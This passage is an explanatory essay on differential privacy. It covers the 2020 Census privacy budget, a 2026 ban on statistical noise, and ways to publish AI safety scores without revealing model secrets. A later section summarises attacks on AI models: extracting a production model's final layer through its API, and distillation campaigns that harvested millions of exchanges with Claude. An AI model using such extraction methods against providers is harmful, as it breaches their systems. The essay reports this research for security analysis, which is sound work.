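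The Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior U.S. Census Bureau officials, set the budget. On June 9, 2021, the Bureau announced in *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021) a total epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting file, with 17.14 for data on persons and 2.47 for data on housing units. The corresponding rho is 2.63, with 2.56 for persons and 0.07 for housing units. The epsilons assume a delta of 10⁻¹⁰.

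Rho is the more reliable figure. The Bureau converted the two rhos separately and added the epsilons, and Abowd and colleagues say that adding the rhos first and converting once is more accurate. With the conversion formula given earlier, a rho of 2.63 corresponds to an epsilon of 18.2. (The same formula gives 17.9 for the persons file alone, so the published 17.14 evidently comes from a tighter conversion.)

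The Bureau tested its settings on data from the 2010 census, because settings chosen by testing on the 2020 data would have revealed something about those data. It published a series of test releases that outsiders could compare with the original 2010 tables.

| Release | Rho | Epsilon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2019 and May 2020 tests | – | 6 (delta 0) |
| September and November 2020 tests | 0.1885 | 4.36 |
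| April 2021 test, main version | 1.095 | 11.14 |
| Final redistricting file | 2.63 | 18.2 |

Each epsilon in the last three rows comes from a single conversion at delta = 10⁻¹⁰. The Bureau's announcement gives 12.2 for the April test because the Bureau added two separate epsilons there too.

The budget rose to 1.095 to meet a target for redistricting. In areas with at least 500 people, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to be within 5 percentage points of the original figure at least 95% of the time. Voting rights cases often depend on whether a group is a majority in a district. To find the smallest budget that met the target, the team gave every geographic level except one an unlimited budget and searched for the smallest rho that the remaining level needed. It then combined the levels from the nation downwards and raised their budgets whenever the results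 missed the target. The experiments took about five months.

Users then examined the April test and asked for more accuracy for towns, tracts, tribal areas, race and ethnicity statistics, and housing occupancy. The committee agreed to most of these requests and more than doubled rho. With the final settings, towns and similar places with at least about 200 people met the redistricting target. The committee refused a request for nearly perfect block data because granting it would have made the privacy protection useless.

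The Bureau mostly fixed the accuracy it wanted and looked for the smallest budget that would achieve it, whereas textbooks usually fix the budget and look for the most accurate statistics it allows. Cumings-Menon and colleagues, who describe the same process for a later file, say this was partly because most of the feedback concerned data quality rather than confidentiality. People notice errors in a county figure they need for a grant application, but not a slight increase in the exposure of their own records. A committee that mainly hears complaints about accuracy will tend to raise the budget.

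Extra budget also brings diminishing returns. In a later experiment, 10% more rho reduced errors by only about 3%.

### How later products added to the total

The figure of 19.61 covers only one file. The Demographic and Housing Characteristics File, which followed in 2023, includes single years of age and family relationships, and divides people into 1.2 million possible types per block instead of 2,016. Its persons tables used a further rho of 4.96 and its household tables 7.70. The Bureau also published measures of the new tables' accuracy. These compare the published figures with the confidential ones, so they also needed noise and used another 0.7.

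The two sets of persons tables have a combined rho of 7.52, which converts to an epsilon of about 34 at the same delta. Quoting 19.61 as the budget of the 2020 census therefore leaves out most of it. The Bureau forced the new file to agree with the redistricting file, so it could reuse the published counts without using any more of the privacy budget.

The next file covered nearly 3,000 detailed race and ethnicity groupings, such as Basque, Thai and Navajo Nation. A fixed table for every group in every county would have been mostly noise. The Bureau used a different algorithm, SafeTab-P (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025), which takes a noisy count of a group's population in an area and uses that count to decide how much detail to publish. The smallest groups get only a total, while larger ones get a breakdown by sex and 4, 9 or 23 age ranges. Because this choice depends only on the noisy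 count, it is post-processing and uses no more of the privacy budget.

Sensitivity is harder to handle in SafeTab-P than in the redistricting file because a person can report up to eight races and one ethnicity, so one record can affect nine detailed groups in the same county. The noise must be large enough to cover that maximum, even though few people reach it. SafeTab-P and the TopDown Algorithm use different methods but the same zCDP accounting, so the Bureau can add their privacy losses together.

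### What so large an epsilon still promises

An epsilon of 19.61 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about 330 million. As with the count published 100 times, this bound describes very unlucky outputs. It also assumes an attacker trying to distinguish two records that differ in every way the tables measure.

The published shares of rho can be used to calculate how often an attacker would guess correctly about one person. Suppose the attacker knows everyone else's record and is choosing between two equally likely possibilities for that person. With Gaussian noise, the best guess is right with probability Φ(√(rho/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and rho is summed only over the questions whose answers differ between the two possibilities. For example, only the block-level counts help an attacker work out which of two neighbouring blocks in the same block group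 someone lives on. The counts of total population don't help an attacker guess someone's race.

| What the attacker doesn't know | Relevant rho | Best guess is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of two blocks in one block group | 0.103 | 59% of the time |
| Which of two races, with all else known | 1.01 | 76% |
| Which of two completely different records | 2.56 | 87% |

These figures cover the persons tables in the redistricting file and do not account for the exact totals. Including the persons tables in the 2023 file raises the last figure to about 97%.

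The person's exact location therefore has fairly strong protection, even against an attacker with unrealistically good information. That protection improved even though the total budget rose. The April 2021 test assigned half its persons budget to blocks, which would have let the attacker choose the right block about 70% of the time. The final version moved most of that share to larger areas. Race has weaker protection, but dividing the same total epsilon differently could reverse the two, so a single epsilon for a large collection of statistics is a poor guide to how well any particular secret is protected.

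### The unused part of the budget

The Bureau's accounting also overstated the loss. zCDP gives an upper limit on epsilon for each delta, and the true value can be lower. Su, Su and Wang recalculated the loss with f-differential privacy, which tracks the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses. They also used the whole-number noise directly instead of approximating it with a continuous curve.

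The study used the 2023 file, which has eight geographic levels instead of six. At delta = 10⁻¹¹, the true epsilon was lower than the Bureau's at every level, by 8.50% for states and up to 13.76% for blocks. The state-level figure was 10.13 rather than 11.07. The Bureau's noise therefore gave more protection than the Bureau had promised. With better accounting, the Bureau could have matched its promised epsilon at each level using noise with 15% to 25% less variance.

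The gain is smaller for the whole file. When Su and colleagues combined all eight levels, they found that variance could be reduced by 8.59%, which would lower the typical size of the noise by about 4%. Their calculation uses the settings of an August 2022 test release and assumes equal noise for all ten questions within a level, but the final settings gave some questions several times more budget than others. The result is good evidence that the accounting was loose, but it doesn't measure how much budget the published 2020 tables left over.

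### The 2026 ban on noise

On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26) prohibited "noise infusion" in all statistical products of the department's Census Bureau and Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order makes coarsening, such as rounding or combining categories, the preferred method. It allows suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely destroy a product's accuracy or usefulness.

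The department bases its case on accuracy. The order names accurate and objective information as a primary objective and declares any use of noise inconsistent with department policy, but it doesn't present evidence or compare error rates. In August the U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* said that noise had led to concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics, and called the order "a positive shift".

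This complaint has some merit. An error of a few people hardly matters in a county's count but can be serious in a block's, and some of the results look absurd. Cumings-Menon and colleagues acknowledge that the 2023 file contains blocks with occupied homes but no people, because the Bureau processed persons and households separately.

But coarsening causes errors too. If the Bureau rounded every county's population to the nearest 10, the average error would be about 2.5 people, compared with 1.75 in the Bureau's test with noise. *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), from the Association of Public Data Users (APDU), says modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. It adds that even critics of the 2020 method worry about the order, because small communities may lose their statistics altogether. Desfontaines argues in *Banning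 noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that removing a tool doesn't remove the trade-off between privacy and accuracy.

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied on July 2 in *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026), a post that many other researchers signed. She argues that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both. Besides differential privacy, the ban covers the swapping that the Bureau had used since 1990 and the noise it had added to its workforce statistics since 2002. Dwork also argues that coarsening can fail to protect anyone, and gives an example in which totals for a few breweries and bottling companies overlap.

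The post accuses the department of acting for political reasons and bypassing required procedures. It quotes the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, Russell Vought, which complained that differential privacy would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. Dwork responds that the Census Act already forbids publishing data that identify individuals. The order itself rules out any interpretation that conflicts with the law. So if coarsening can't keep a table confidential, the Bureau will have to withhold figures.

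The technical argument against a total ban seems stronger than the argument for it. The department could have addressed the accuracy complaint with a larger privacy budget or by publishing fewer block-level tables. Abowd and colleagues' results also suggest giving users the unbiased noisy counts and accepting some negative numbers. The Bureau has released its noisy counts for the 2020 files, so researchers can already work from them.

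Under its August plans, the Bureau will apply the order only to new products. The published 2020 results won't change, and internal files that already contain noise remain usable if nobody adds more. The Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise. It plans a test release for the 2030 census in mid-2027 and expects to finish changing the American Community Survey, its large annual household survey, by 2029. Most economic indicators already rely on suppression and won't change. Some employment statistics will keep their noise for now because the Bureau's agreements with the states that supply the data require it.

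The order has already delayed one major release. On August 4 the Bureau announced that it would indefinitely delay the survey's one-year estimates for 2025. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, called this a direct result of the order in a letter to the commerce secretary. Later that month, Bureau officials conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026). Redistricting data could be among the losses, Wang (2026) reported for NPR in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. As of early December 2026, the department doesn't appear to have changed or withdrawn the order.

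DAO 216-26 applies only to what the Census Bureau and the BEA disseminate. Other federal agencies, state offices such as Cal OES, and private companies can still publish statistics with noise. Outside researchers who use the Bureau's confidential data may also do so in their own reports, and Bureau employees may do so in academic papers if they state that the views are their own.

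## What changes when the protected thing is a model instead of a person?

When a developer publishes a pass rate "with epsilon = 1", the guarantee means nothing until the developer names the protected unit. Differential privacy compares neighbouring datasets, and *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022) points out that the publisher decides which datasets are neighbours. The dissertation *Topics in privacy data privacy and differential privacy* (2025) lists five building blocks of a guarantee, including the budget and a distance between inputs. The person was the obvious unit for the Census Bureau, but a developer has at least six candidates.

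In the table below, the pass rate is the share of n graded items (test questions, conversations or incidents) with a good result. Neighbouring datasets differ by a change to one unit, as in the 2006 paper. The last column gives the scale, in percentage points, of the Laplace noise that an invented example would need at epsilon = 1.

| Protected unit | Neighbouring datasets | Sensitivity of the pass rate | Noise scale in an example |
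| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | Two logs of n graded conversations that differ only in one user's conversations, at most m of them | m/n | 20 of 1,000 conversations: 2 points |
| Incident | Two lists of n incidents, graded by whether the safeguards held, that differ in one incident | 1/n | 1 of 20 incidents: 5 points |
| Test question | One model's results on two tests of n questions that differ in one question | 1/n | 1 of 1,000 questions: 0.1 points |
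| Training record | Two training sets that differ in one record, with a model trained on each | Up to 1, since ordinary training puts no firm limit on one record's effect | 100 points |
| Company | Two pools of n results that differ only in one company's results, m of them | m/n | 200 of 1,000 results: 20 points |
| Whole model | Any two models on the same test | 1 | 100 points |

At the same epsilon, the noise ranges from a tenth of a point to the whole scale, depending on the unit protected. Small noise doesn't protect a developer's secrets about its model. With the test question as the unit, the published pass rate is almost exact, so readers learn whatever it implies about the model. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding mean-zero noise to every bar of a histogram hides the individual records but still lets anyone estimate the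 average of the data. Differential privacy is designed to let readers learn facts about the whole dataset, so a developer that wants to hide facts about the model itself has to make the model the unit.

### A dataset with one record

Suppose any two models count as neighbours. A model's refusal rate comes from that model alone, so the dataset has one record, and changing that record replaces the whole dataset. Differential privacy with delta = 0 then requires that no set of outputs be more than exp(epsilon) times as likely with one model as with any other.

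Let S be the set of published results that would lead a reader to call the model unsafe. If a safe model's result falls in S 5% of the time, the false-alarm rate is 5%. At epsilon = 1, an unsafe model's result can fall in S at most e times as often, or 13.6% of the time. This limit holds for every S, so it doesn't depend on the number of test questions, the kind of noise the publisher uses or the reader's skill. A small delta raises the limit only by delta.

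The same limit applies to the outputs outside S. An unsafe model must escape the flag at least exp(−epsilon) times as often as a safe one does. This second limit takes over once epsilon is large:

| Total epsilon | Most unsafe models a test can catch with 5% false alarms |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 36.9% |
| 2.94 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.4% |

If a regulator applied the test at epsilon = 1 to 100 models, 10 of them unsafe, it would flag four or five safe models and, on average, 1.4 unsafe ones. To catch 95% of the unsafe models while still flagging only 5% of the safe ones, exp(epsilon) must be at least 0.95/0.05 = 19, which means an epsilon of at least ln 19, or about 2.94. But at that epsilon, someone who is 50% sure of any secret about the model could become 95% sure. The guarantee covers every fact about the model equally, so a developer can't loosen it for safety without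 also loosening it for trade secrets.

Pure differential privacy also limits the total information released, and Nuradha and Goldfeld cite a result that the mutual information between one record and the output, given all the other records, is at most epsilon nats. (Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the record, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.) Here the model is the only record, and the budget covers all releases together. Under a total epsilon of 1, everything the developer ever publishes about the model therefore reveals at most 1.44 bits, less than the 1.58 bits needed to identify which of three equally likely safety levels it has. For a single yes-or-no question, the maximum is only about 0.16 bits, because the publisher can give the right answer at most 73% of the time.

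A privacy budget that protects the whole model therefore limits the very information the public is supposed to get. Averaging over many models would help, since one model among 50 can move the average by at most 1/50, but readers would then learn hardly anything about a particular model.

### No free lunch

This difficulty isn't unique to models. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved that no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data were generated and what the attacker already knows. They called this a "no free lunch" theorem, and *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Machanavajjhala, 2012) explains it to students.

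The theorem's standard for usefulness is very low. A release counts as useful if there are k possible datasets that its outputs reliably tell apart, for example a table with fewer than 100 people and one with more than a billion. For any secret with k possible values, the theorem shows that, under some distribution of the data, the secret looks completely random before the release, yet an attacker who knows the distribution can almost always work it out from the release.

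Suppose published refusal rates reliably distinguish cautious models from permissive ones. An attacker who knows that a developer trains its cautious models on licensed text and its permissive ones on scraped text can then infer the source of a model's training text from its refusal rate. The publisher can't rule out that an attacker has this kind of knowledge, so the only protection is to publish refusal rates that can't be used to tell models apart.

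Machanavajjhala also works out that "assumptionless" privacy would require every pair of possible datasets to give nearly the same outputs. A count of cancer patients would have to look much the same whether everyone in the table was ill or nobody was, so the noise would have to be about as large as the number of people in the table. Treating any two models as neighbours imposes the same condition. A developer that wants to protect the whole model is therefore asking for assumptionless privacy, and the 13.6% figure results from that requirement.

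### Treating only similar models as neighbours

One way to relax the condition is to let the protection fade with distance. Under metric differential privacy, for any two models x and x′ and any set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(epsilon · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S],

where d measures how different the two models are. Similar models have to look alike in the published figures, while very different ones may look different.

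Let d be the difference between the models' true refusal rates in percentage points, and let epsilon be 0.2 per point. Laplace noise with a scale of 5 points then satisfies the condition. Suppose a safe model refuses 98% of harmful requests and an unsafe one refuses 78%. A reader who calls a model unsafe when its published rate is below 86.5% wrongly flags the safe model 5% of the time and catches the unsafe one 91% of the time, a large improvement on 13.6%. But small differences stay hidden. A reader trying to tell whether an update lowered the refusal rate by 2 points or left it unchanged would be right only 59% of the time, and a safety regulator may want to see exactly these small declines between versions.

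Choosing d is difficult, as Lin and colleagues also point out in their brief mention of the idea. Distance between weights would be a poor choice. Reordering the units within a neural network layer, along with their connections, can greatly change the list of weights without changing the network's behaviour. A little extra training can also change which requests a model refuses while barely changing the weights.

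Measuring distance by behaviour makes more sense, but the developer then can't tell how well a fact such as the parameter count is protected without knowing how it affects refusals. Two models with the same refusal rate are at distance zero, so nobody can tell them apart from the published figure, even if one has ten times as many parameters. But if the larger size raises the refusal rate by 20 points, the release can multiply an attacker's odds about the size by exp(4), or about 55. Definitions based on named secrets require the developer to write down how size affects refusals.

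### Naming the secrets

The most general of these definitions comes from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in *Pufferfish*. The publisher supplies three things: a set of statements that might be sensitive, a set of pairs of statements that attackers must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions θ that describe how the data might have come about. Each distribution represents the beliefs of one possible attacker. A release procedure M satisfies Pufferfish privacy if, for every listed pair (s₁, s₂), every θ under which both statements are possible and every output ω,

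Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₁, θ] ≤ exp(epsilon) · Pr[M(Data) = ω | s₂, θ],

and the same holds with s₁ and s₂ exchanged. An attacker with one of the assumed beliefs can therefore change the odds between s₁ and s₂ by a factor of at most exp(epsilon).

The protection depends mostly on which pairs of statements are listed as ones readers shouldn't be able to tell apart. In Kifer and Machanavajjhala's example, a hospital lists the pair "Bob has cancer" and "Bob has AIDS" but leaves out "Bob is healthy" and "Bob is not healthy". Readers are then allowed to learn that Bob is ill, but not which disease he has. A developer could list "the model has about 500 billion parameters" and "the model has about a trillion", and leave out every pair of statements about how often the model refuses. In theory, this separates secrets from safety information, which the whole-model guarantee can't do.

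Several later definitions adapt the idea to secrets about a whole dataset:

- Attribute privacy, from Zhang, Ohrimenko and Cummings (2021), in *Attribute Privacy*, applies Pufferfish to the values in one column of a table. It can protect a property of the actual data, such as the share of a hospital's patients with a disease, or a parameter of the process behind the data. For a developer, that is the difference between hiding how much medical text a training set contains and hiding the recipe for sampling it.
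- Distribution privacy drops the statements and lists pairs of distributions directly. For each pair (θ₁, θ₂), it requires Pr[M(Data) ∈ S | θ₁] ≤ exp(epsilon) · Pr[M(Data) ∈ S | θ₂] + delta.
- Summary statistic privacy, from Lin and colleagues, measures the risk as the probability that the best attacker guesses the secret number to within a chosen tolerance. Their examples of secrets include the proportions of different server types that a cloud provider owns.
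- Statistic maximal leakage, from Wang, Lin and Fanti (2024), in *Statistic Maximal Leakage*, compares the chance of guessing one named secret after the release with the chance before it: log(Pr[correct guess after] / Pr[best guess correct before]). It takes the worst case over attackers and over their prior beliefs.

Both guessing measures average over the possible outputs, so they are less strict than an odds bound. Suppose a procedure publishes a yes-or-no secret 1% of the time and otherwise publishes nothing. Its statistic maximal leakage is log 1.01, or about 0.01, but no finite epsilon holds for it with delta = 0.

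Wang and colleagues also show that coarsening can provide a formal guarantee. They sort the possible values of the secret into bins and release data consistent with the middle of the bin that contains the true value. With 100 possible values in four bins of 25, the leakage is log 4, so an attacker's chance of guessing correctly grows at most fourfold. They prove that calculating the leakage of an arbitrary procedure is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for all cases. An efficient method does exist for procedures without randomness.

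### How much noise a named secret needs

The noise needed to protect a person in a table depends on how much one record can change the statistic, while the noise needed to protect a named secret depends on how far the secret shifts the statistic's whole distribution. In 2017, Song and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein mechanism, a general method for setting the noise for such secrets.

The infinity-Wasserstein distance, W, measures how far the statistic's distribution under s₁ is from its distribution under s₂. If the first distribution is a pile of sand to be reshaped into the second, each way of moving the sand has a longest distance that any grain travels. W is the smallest of these longest distances. The publisher finds the largest W over all listed pairs and all assumed distributions, and adds Laplace noise with scale equal to that W divided by epsilon.

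A few stray grains can ruin the calculation. Chen and Ohrimenko (2023), in *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms*, give an example with four possible values, 1, 2, 3 and 100. One distribution gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the other gives 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Some of the probability has to travel from 100 to 3, so W is 97. If the publisher may ignore a tenth of the probability, no remaining piece has to travel more than 1. Chen and Ohrimenko prove that the publisher can use the smaller distance if it adds the ignored probability to delta. (A real delta would have to be far smaller than a tenth.)

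Computing W can also take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues warn that the number of distances to calculate may grow exponentially. For a single published number, *Multi-user Pufferfish Privacy* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much easier equivalent calculation. It matches the lowest part of one distribution with the lowest part of the other, continues upwards in order, and takes the longest distance between matched points. If one distribution is the other shifted along the scale, every point moves by the same amount, and W is the difference between the averages.

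Chen and Ohrimenko tested methods based on such shifts on records from the 1994 US census. They drew groups of 100 people and published five statistics about each group: average age, average years of education, average working hours, the number of women and the number of people who had never married. The secret was whether 45% or 55% of the group earned more than $50,000. The attacker trained a simple classifier on 200 sample groups drawn from other census records that included incomes. On new groups, the classifier guessed correctly 75% of the time when the statistics were exact. At epsilon = 0.1, the noise reduced its accuracy to close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

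The table gives the combined error over the five statistics with Gaussian noise and delta = 0.001.

| Method | Epsilon = 0.2 | Epsilon = 1 | Epsilon = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Differential privacy for the whole group of 100 | 7,395 | 1,540 | 293 |
| Noise scaled to the shift in averages | 177 | 35 | 7.1 |
| Noise only in the direction of the shift, reduced for natural variation | 70 | 13 | 1.2 |

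Protecting all 100 records as a group corresponds to protecting the whole model, and it makes the released figures meaningless. Protecting only a named secret cuts the error by a factor of more than 40 at epsilon = 1, and by more than 100 with the best method. But the best method's error is roughly inversely proportional to epsilon, so at 0.1, where the attack was close to guessing, it would still be about 140, and two of the five statistics are counts that can't exceed 100. This method puts all its noise into the one combination of the five figures that changes with the secret and leaves the other combinations exact. A developer with a long table of scores might similarly blur only the combination that reveals its secret.

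The experiment is good evidence that specifying which secret to protect reduces the noise needed. It is weaker evidence about protection against attackers, because it used only one simple classifier, and Chen and Ohrimenko caution that the result doesn't guarantee protection against other attacks.

### Hiding the training mix behind a refusal rate

Suppose a developer wants to publish how often its model refuses harmful requests without revealing which of two training mixes, A or B, it used. From small experiments, it believes that training runs with mix A give refusal rates centred on 94%, and that runs with mix B give the same distribution shifted down 3 points, to 91%. It lists one pair of secrets, "mix A" and "mix B", and one pair of distributions, the refusal rates it expects under each mix.

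Since one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, W is 3 points. At epsilon = 1, the developer adds Laplace noise with a scale of 3 points, which gives a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. An attacker who starts at 50:50 on the mix can't become more than 73% confident, whatever the output. The published rate is still informative about safety. If readers accept a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a model that refuses 94% of requests, they have a more than 99.9% chance of catching one that refuses only 60%.

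But the 3 points were an assumption. The last column below shows what happens if the choice of mix matters more:

| Shift between the mixes | Noise scale at epsilon = 1 | Chance of catching the 60% model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 3 points | Over 99.9% |
| 10 points | 10 points | 83% |
| 30 points | 30 points | 16% |
| Whole model protected | 100 points | 7% |

If mix B leaves out most of the examples that teach a model to refuse, the refusal rate may well shift by 30 points, and hiding the mix means hiding the refusal rate. No choice of definition avoids this, because when the secret is the reason a model is unsafe, telling the public about the danger also reveals something about the secret.

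The developer also has to estimate the assumed distributions. Chen and Ohrimenko had thousands of census records left over for modelling, and estimated each distribution from 1,000 sample groups. No developer can train 1,000 frontier models with each mix, so the developer would have to extrapolate from small models or a few runs, and outsiders couldn't check the result without access to the same secrets. Errors in the assumed distributions also weaken the guarantee. If the true probabilities of the statistic differ from the assumed ones by a factor of up to exp(λ), Chen and Ohrimenko's bound raises epsilon by 2λ. With λ = 0.5, a factor of 1.65, an epsilon of 1 becomes 2.

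Kifer and Machanavajjhala accept that such assumptions are unavoidable but warn that a definition gives poor protection if it is built on a single distribution or omits reasonable beliefs. *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, a post on a website about differential privacy, is more critical. It calls privacy guarantees that rest on assumed distributions much more brittle than the usual assumptions statisticians make about data. If a wrong assumption spoils an estimate in an ordinary analysis, someone can correct it later, but a developer can't take back a secret it has published.

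Attackers may also know exact facts that the publisher forgot to include. Machanavajjhala gives the example of a two-by-two table whose four noisy counts are each differentially private, but whose exact row and column totals are already public. An attacker can then estimate each cell in four ways, once from its own noisy count and once from each of the other three counts combined with the totals. Averaging the four estimates cuts the variance to a quarter, and in larger tables averaging can recover the cells almost exactly. A developer that has published exact scores for the same model elsewhere has a similar problem. *Blowfish Privacy* (He, Machanavajjhala and Ding, 2016) extends differential privacy with a policy that lists publicly known constraints as well as secrets, so the publisher can allow for the constraints it foresees.

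### Why the losses don't always add up

A privacy-loss budget works only if losses add up across releases. Under Pufferfish they may not, because its protection comes partly from the natural randomness of the data, which doesn't change between releases.

Chen and Ohrimenko prove that a publisher needs no noise at all if the statistic already varies enough by itself. If the variation is bell-shaped, hiding a 3-point shift at epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.001 requires a standard deviation of at least 11.3 points. Suppose luck in training makes some models more cautious than others, so that refusal rates vary with a standard deviation of 12 points. The developer tests its model on requests in English and on the same requests in translation. The English refusal rate doesn't depend on the mix, while the translated rate equals it with mix A and is 3 points lower with mix B.

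The exact English rate alone reveals nothing about the mix, so its loss is zero. The exact translated rate meets the guarantee with epsilon = 1 and delta = 0.001. But anyone who has both rates can identify the mix by subtracting one from the other. A difference of zero means mix A, and a difference of 3 points means mix B. The two releases together therefore reveal the secret, even though their losses add up to only 1. Fresh noise on the translated rate would have prevented this, because subtracting the English rate would not remove that noise.

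Bai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, construct a more extreme case. A procedure publishes two complete datasets side by side, the real one and an invented one for which the opposite secret is true. It always puts the dataset that fits s₁ on the left and the one that fits s₂ on the right. If the invented dataset comes from the distribution that the attacker assumes, a single release reveals nothing about which secret is true, so the privacy loss is zero. The next release uses a new invented dataset, so the attacker can identify the real data as the half that stayed the same. Protecting more secrets doesn't necessarily help. Another of their procedures protects every bit of a dataset perfectly when it runs once but reveals all of them after an average of three runs.

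The same trick works against distribution privacy if the two secrets are replaced with two distributions that have no possible datasets in common. Wang and colleagues nevertheless count distribution privacy among the definitions whose losses add. The losses can add for particular procedures, but they don't under the definition in general.

Wang and colleagues prove that the losses do add for their measure, statistic maximal leakage. The drawback is that the measure takes the worst case over prior beliefs. If some possible model trained on mix A would be labeled "high refusal" and some possible model trained on mix B would be labeled "low refusal", then one possible prior belief is that the label always reveals the mix, so publishing even this two-way label counts as complete disclosure. Without assumptions about which beliefs are realistic, the "no free lunch" problem returns.

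Bai and colleagues prove that Pufferfish losses add, and keep adding after post-processing, only if the procedures also satisfy inequalities like those of differential privacy. Every dataset for which s₁ is true needs a partner for which s₂ is true, and the partner must be the same for all the releases. Every release has to be nearly as likely with the partner as with the original. Bai and colleagues also give a way to convert existing differentially private methods into Pufferfish methods whose losses add, by rescaling epsilon according to how strongly the secret influences the rest of the data.

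For a developer, this means every model it might have trained on mix A needs a counterpart trained on mix B with similar results on everything the developer publishes. A 3-point shift on one test is manageable, but if the developer publishes 20 scores and the mix shifts each by 3 points, the total difference is 60 points. Laplace noise at an overall epsilon of 1 then needs a scale of 60 points on every score. On the refusal test alone, the chance of catching the model that refuses only 60% of harmful requests falls from over 99.9% to about 9%. A budget could hide which supplier provided a small part of the training data, if that part hardly affects any score. Parameter count would be much harder to hide, because size tends to affect almost everything a model can do.

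## Can published statistics expose a model's weights or its training data?

Parameter count is hard to hide because it affects almost every score a little. The weights are probably a developer's most valuable secret, but they are much easier to protect because there are too many of them for any realistic list of scores to contain.

### Why scores can't contain the weights

A score published to a tenth of a percentage point can take 1,001 values, so it carries at most about 10 bits of information. A thousand such scores carry at most 10,000 bits. A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. An attacker who made perfect use of the scores would still have to guess all but 10,000 of those bits.

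This limit doesn't depend on the attacker's skill or on what the tests measure. Even an insider who chose the scores to smuggle out weights could fit only 1,250 bytes in them. The limit also applies to exact scores, so a developer doesn't need noise or a privacy-loss budget to stop anyone from reconstructing the weights.

Reconstruction was a real danger for the census because it published many more statistics than there were people, with about 36 cells per person in the 2020 redistricting file alone. A developer would have to release 800 billion scores to publish as many bits as a model's trillion weights contain.

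The figure of 8 trillion bits applies to an attacker who starts out knowing nothing about the weights. Someone who had the training code, the data and the random seeds might regenerate the weights without the scores. An attacker might also settle for a model with roughly the same knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 10,000 bits would fill between 2,500 and 5,000 parameters.

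### Queries reveal much more than scores

People who can query a model directly get far more information than published statistics provide. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20, apart from some ambiguities that don't affect the output. They also found the exact width of the internal layers of a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The final layer is a small part of a model, but nobody had previously extracted precise weights from a commercial language model this way. They told the companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces.

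The attack relied on detailed numerical outputs or controls that the interfaces offered at the time. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security research on commercial models, reports that providers have since restricted these features. An evaluation score does not provide comparable outputs or controls.

The larger problem now is distillation, in which a company trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI described six companies that had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most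 17 bits, so a billion tokens carry at most 17 billion bits. That is more than a million times as much information as 1,000 scores carry, but about 0.2% of the information in a trillion weights.

Distillation therefore copies what a model can do, not its weights. Researchers disagree about how well it works. *From Models to Services* cites an earlier study in which imitators mostly picked up a model's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities, while the NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillation has made developing a frontier model significantly faster and cheaper. The agencies' account is more recent and covers much larger campaigns. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new defences had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%. A privacy-loss budget for published scores would not affect distillation.

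### Estimating a model's size from its scores

The counting argument applies only to large secrets. Suppose a rival already believes that a model has between 100 billion and 10 trillion parameters. Finding the count to within a factor of two means choosing among about seven possibilities, which takes less than 3 bits of information, and a single score could in principle provide that much.

Scores on ordinary reasoning tests are a poor guide to a model's size because developers keep getting more ability out of each parameter. Li notes that a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 can match one with 70 billion from 2023 on some well-known benchmarks. Tests of obscure facts are a better guide because a model has to store facts it can't work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a minor museum, and larger models have room for more of them.

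Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, and removed 89 that turned out to be ambiguous or wrong. He then tested 93 models whose sizes are public, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The relationship was roughly

accuracy (%) = 24.2 + 15.9 · log10(parameters in billions),

so a model ten times as large scored about 16 points higher. To check the method, Li left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the others and used it to predict the missing model's size. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.48. It was within a factor of 2 for 72% of the models and within a factor of 3 for 86%. For a new model, the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of 3.2 in each direction.

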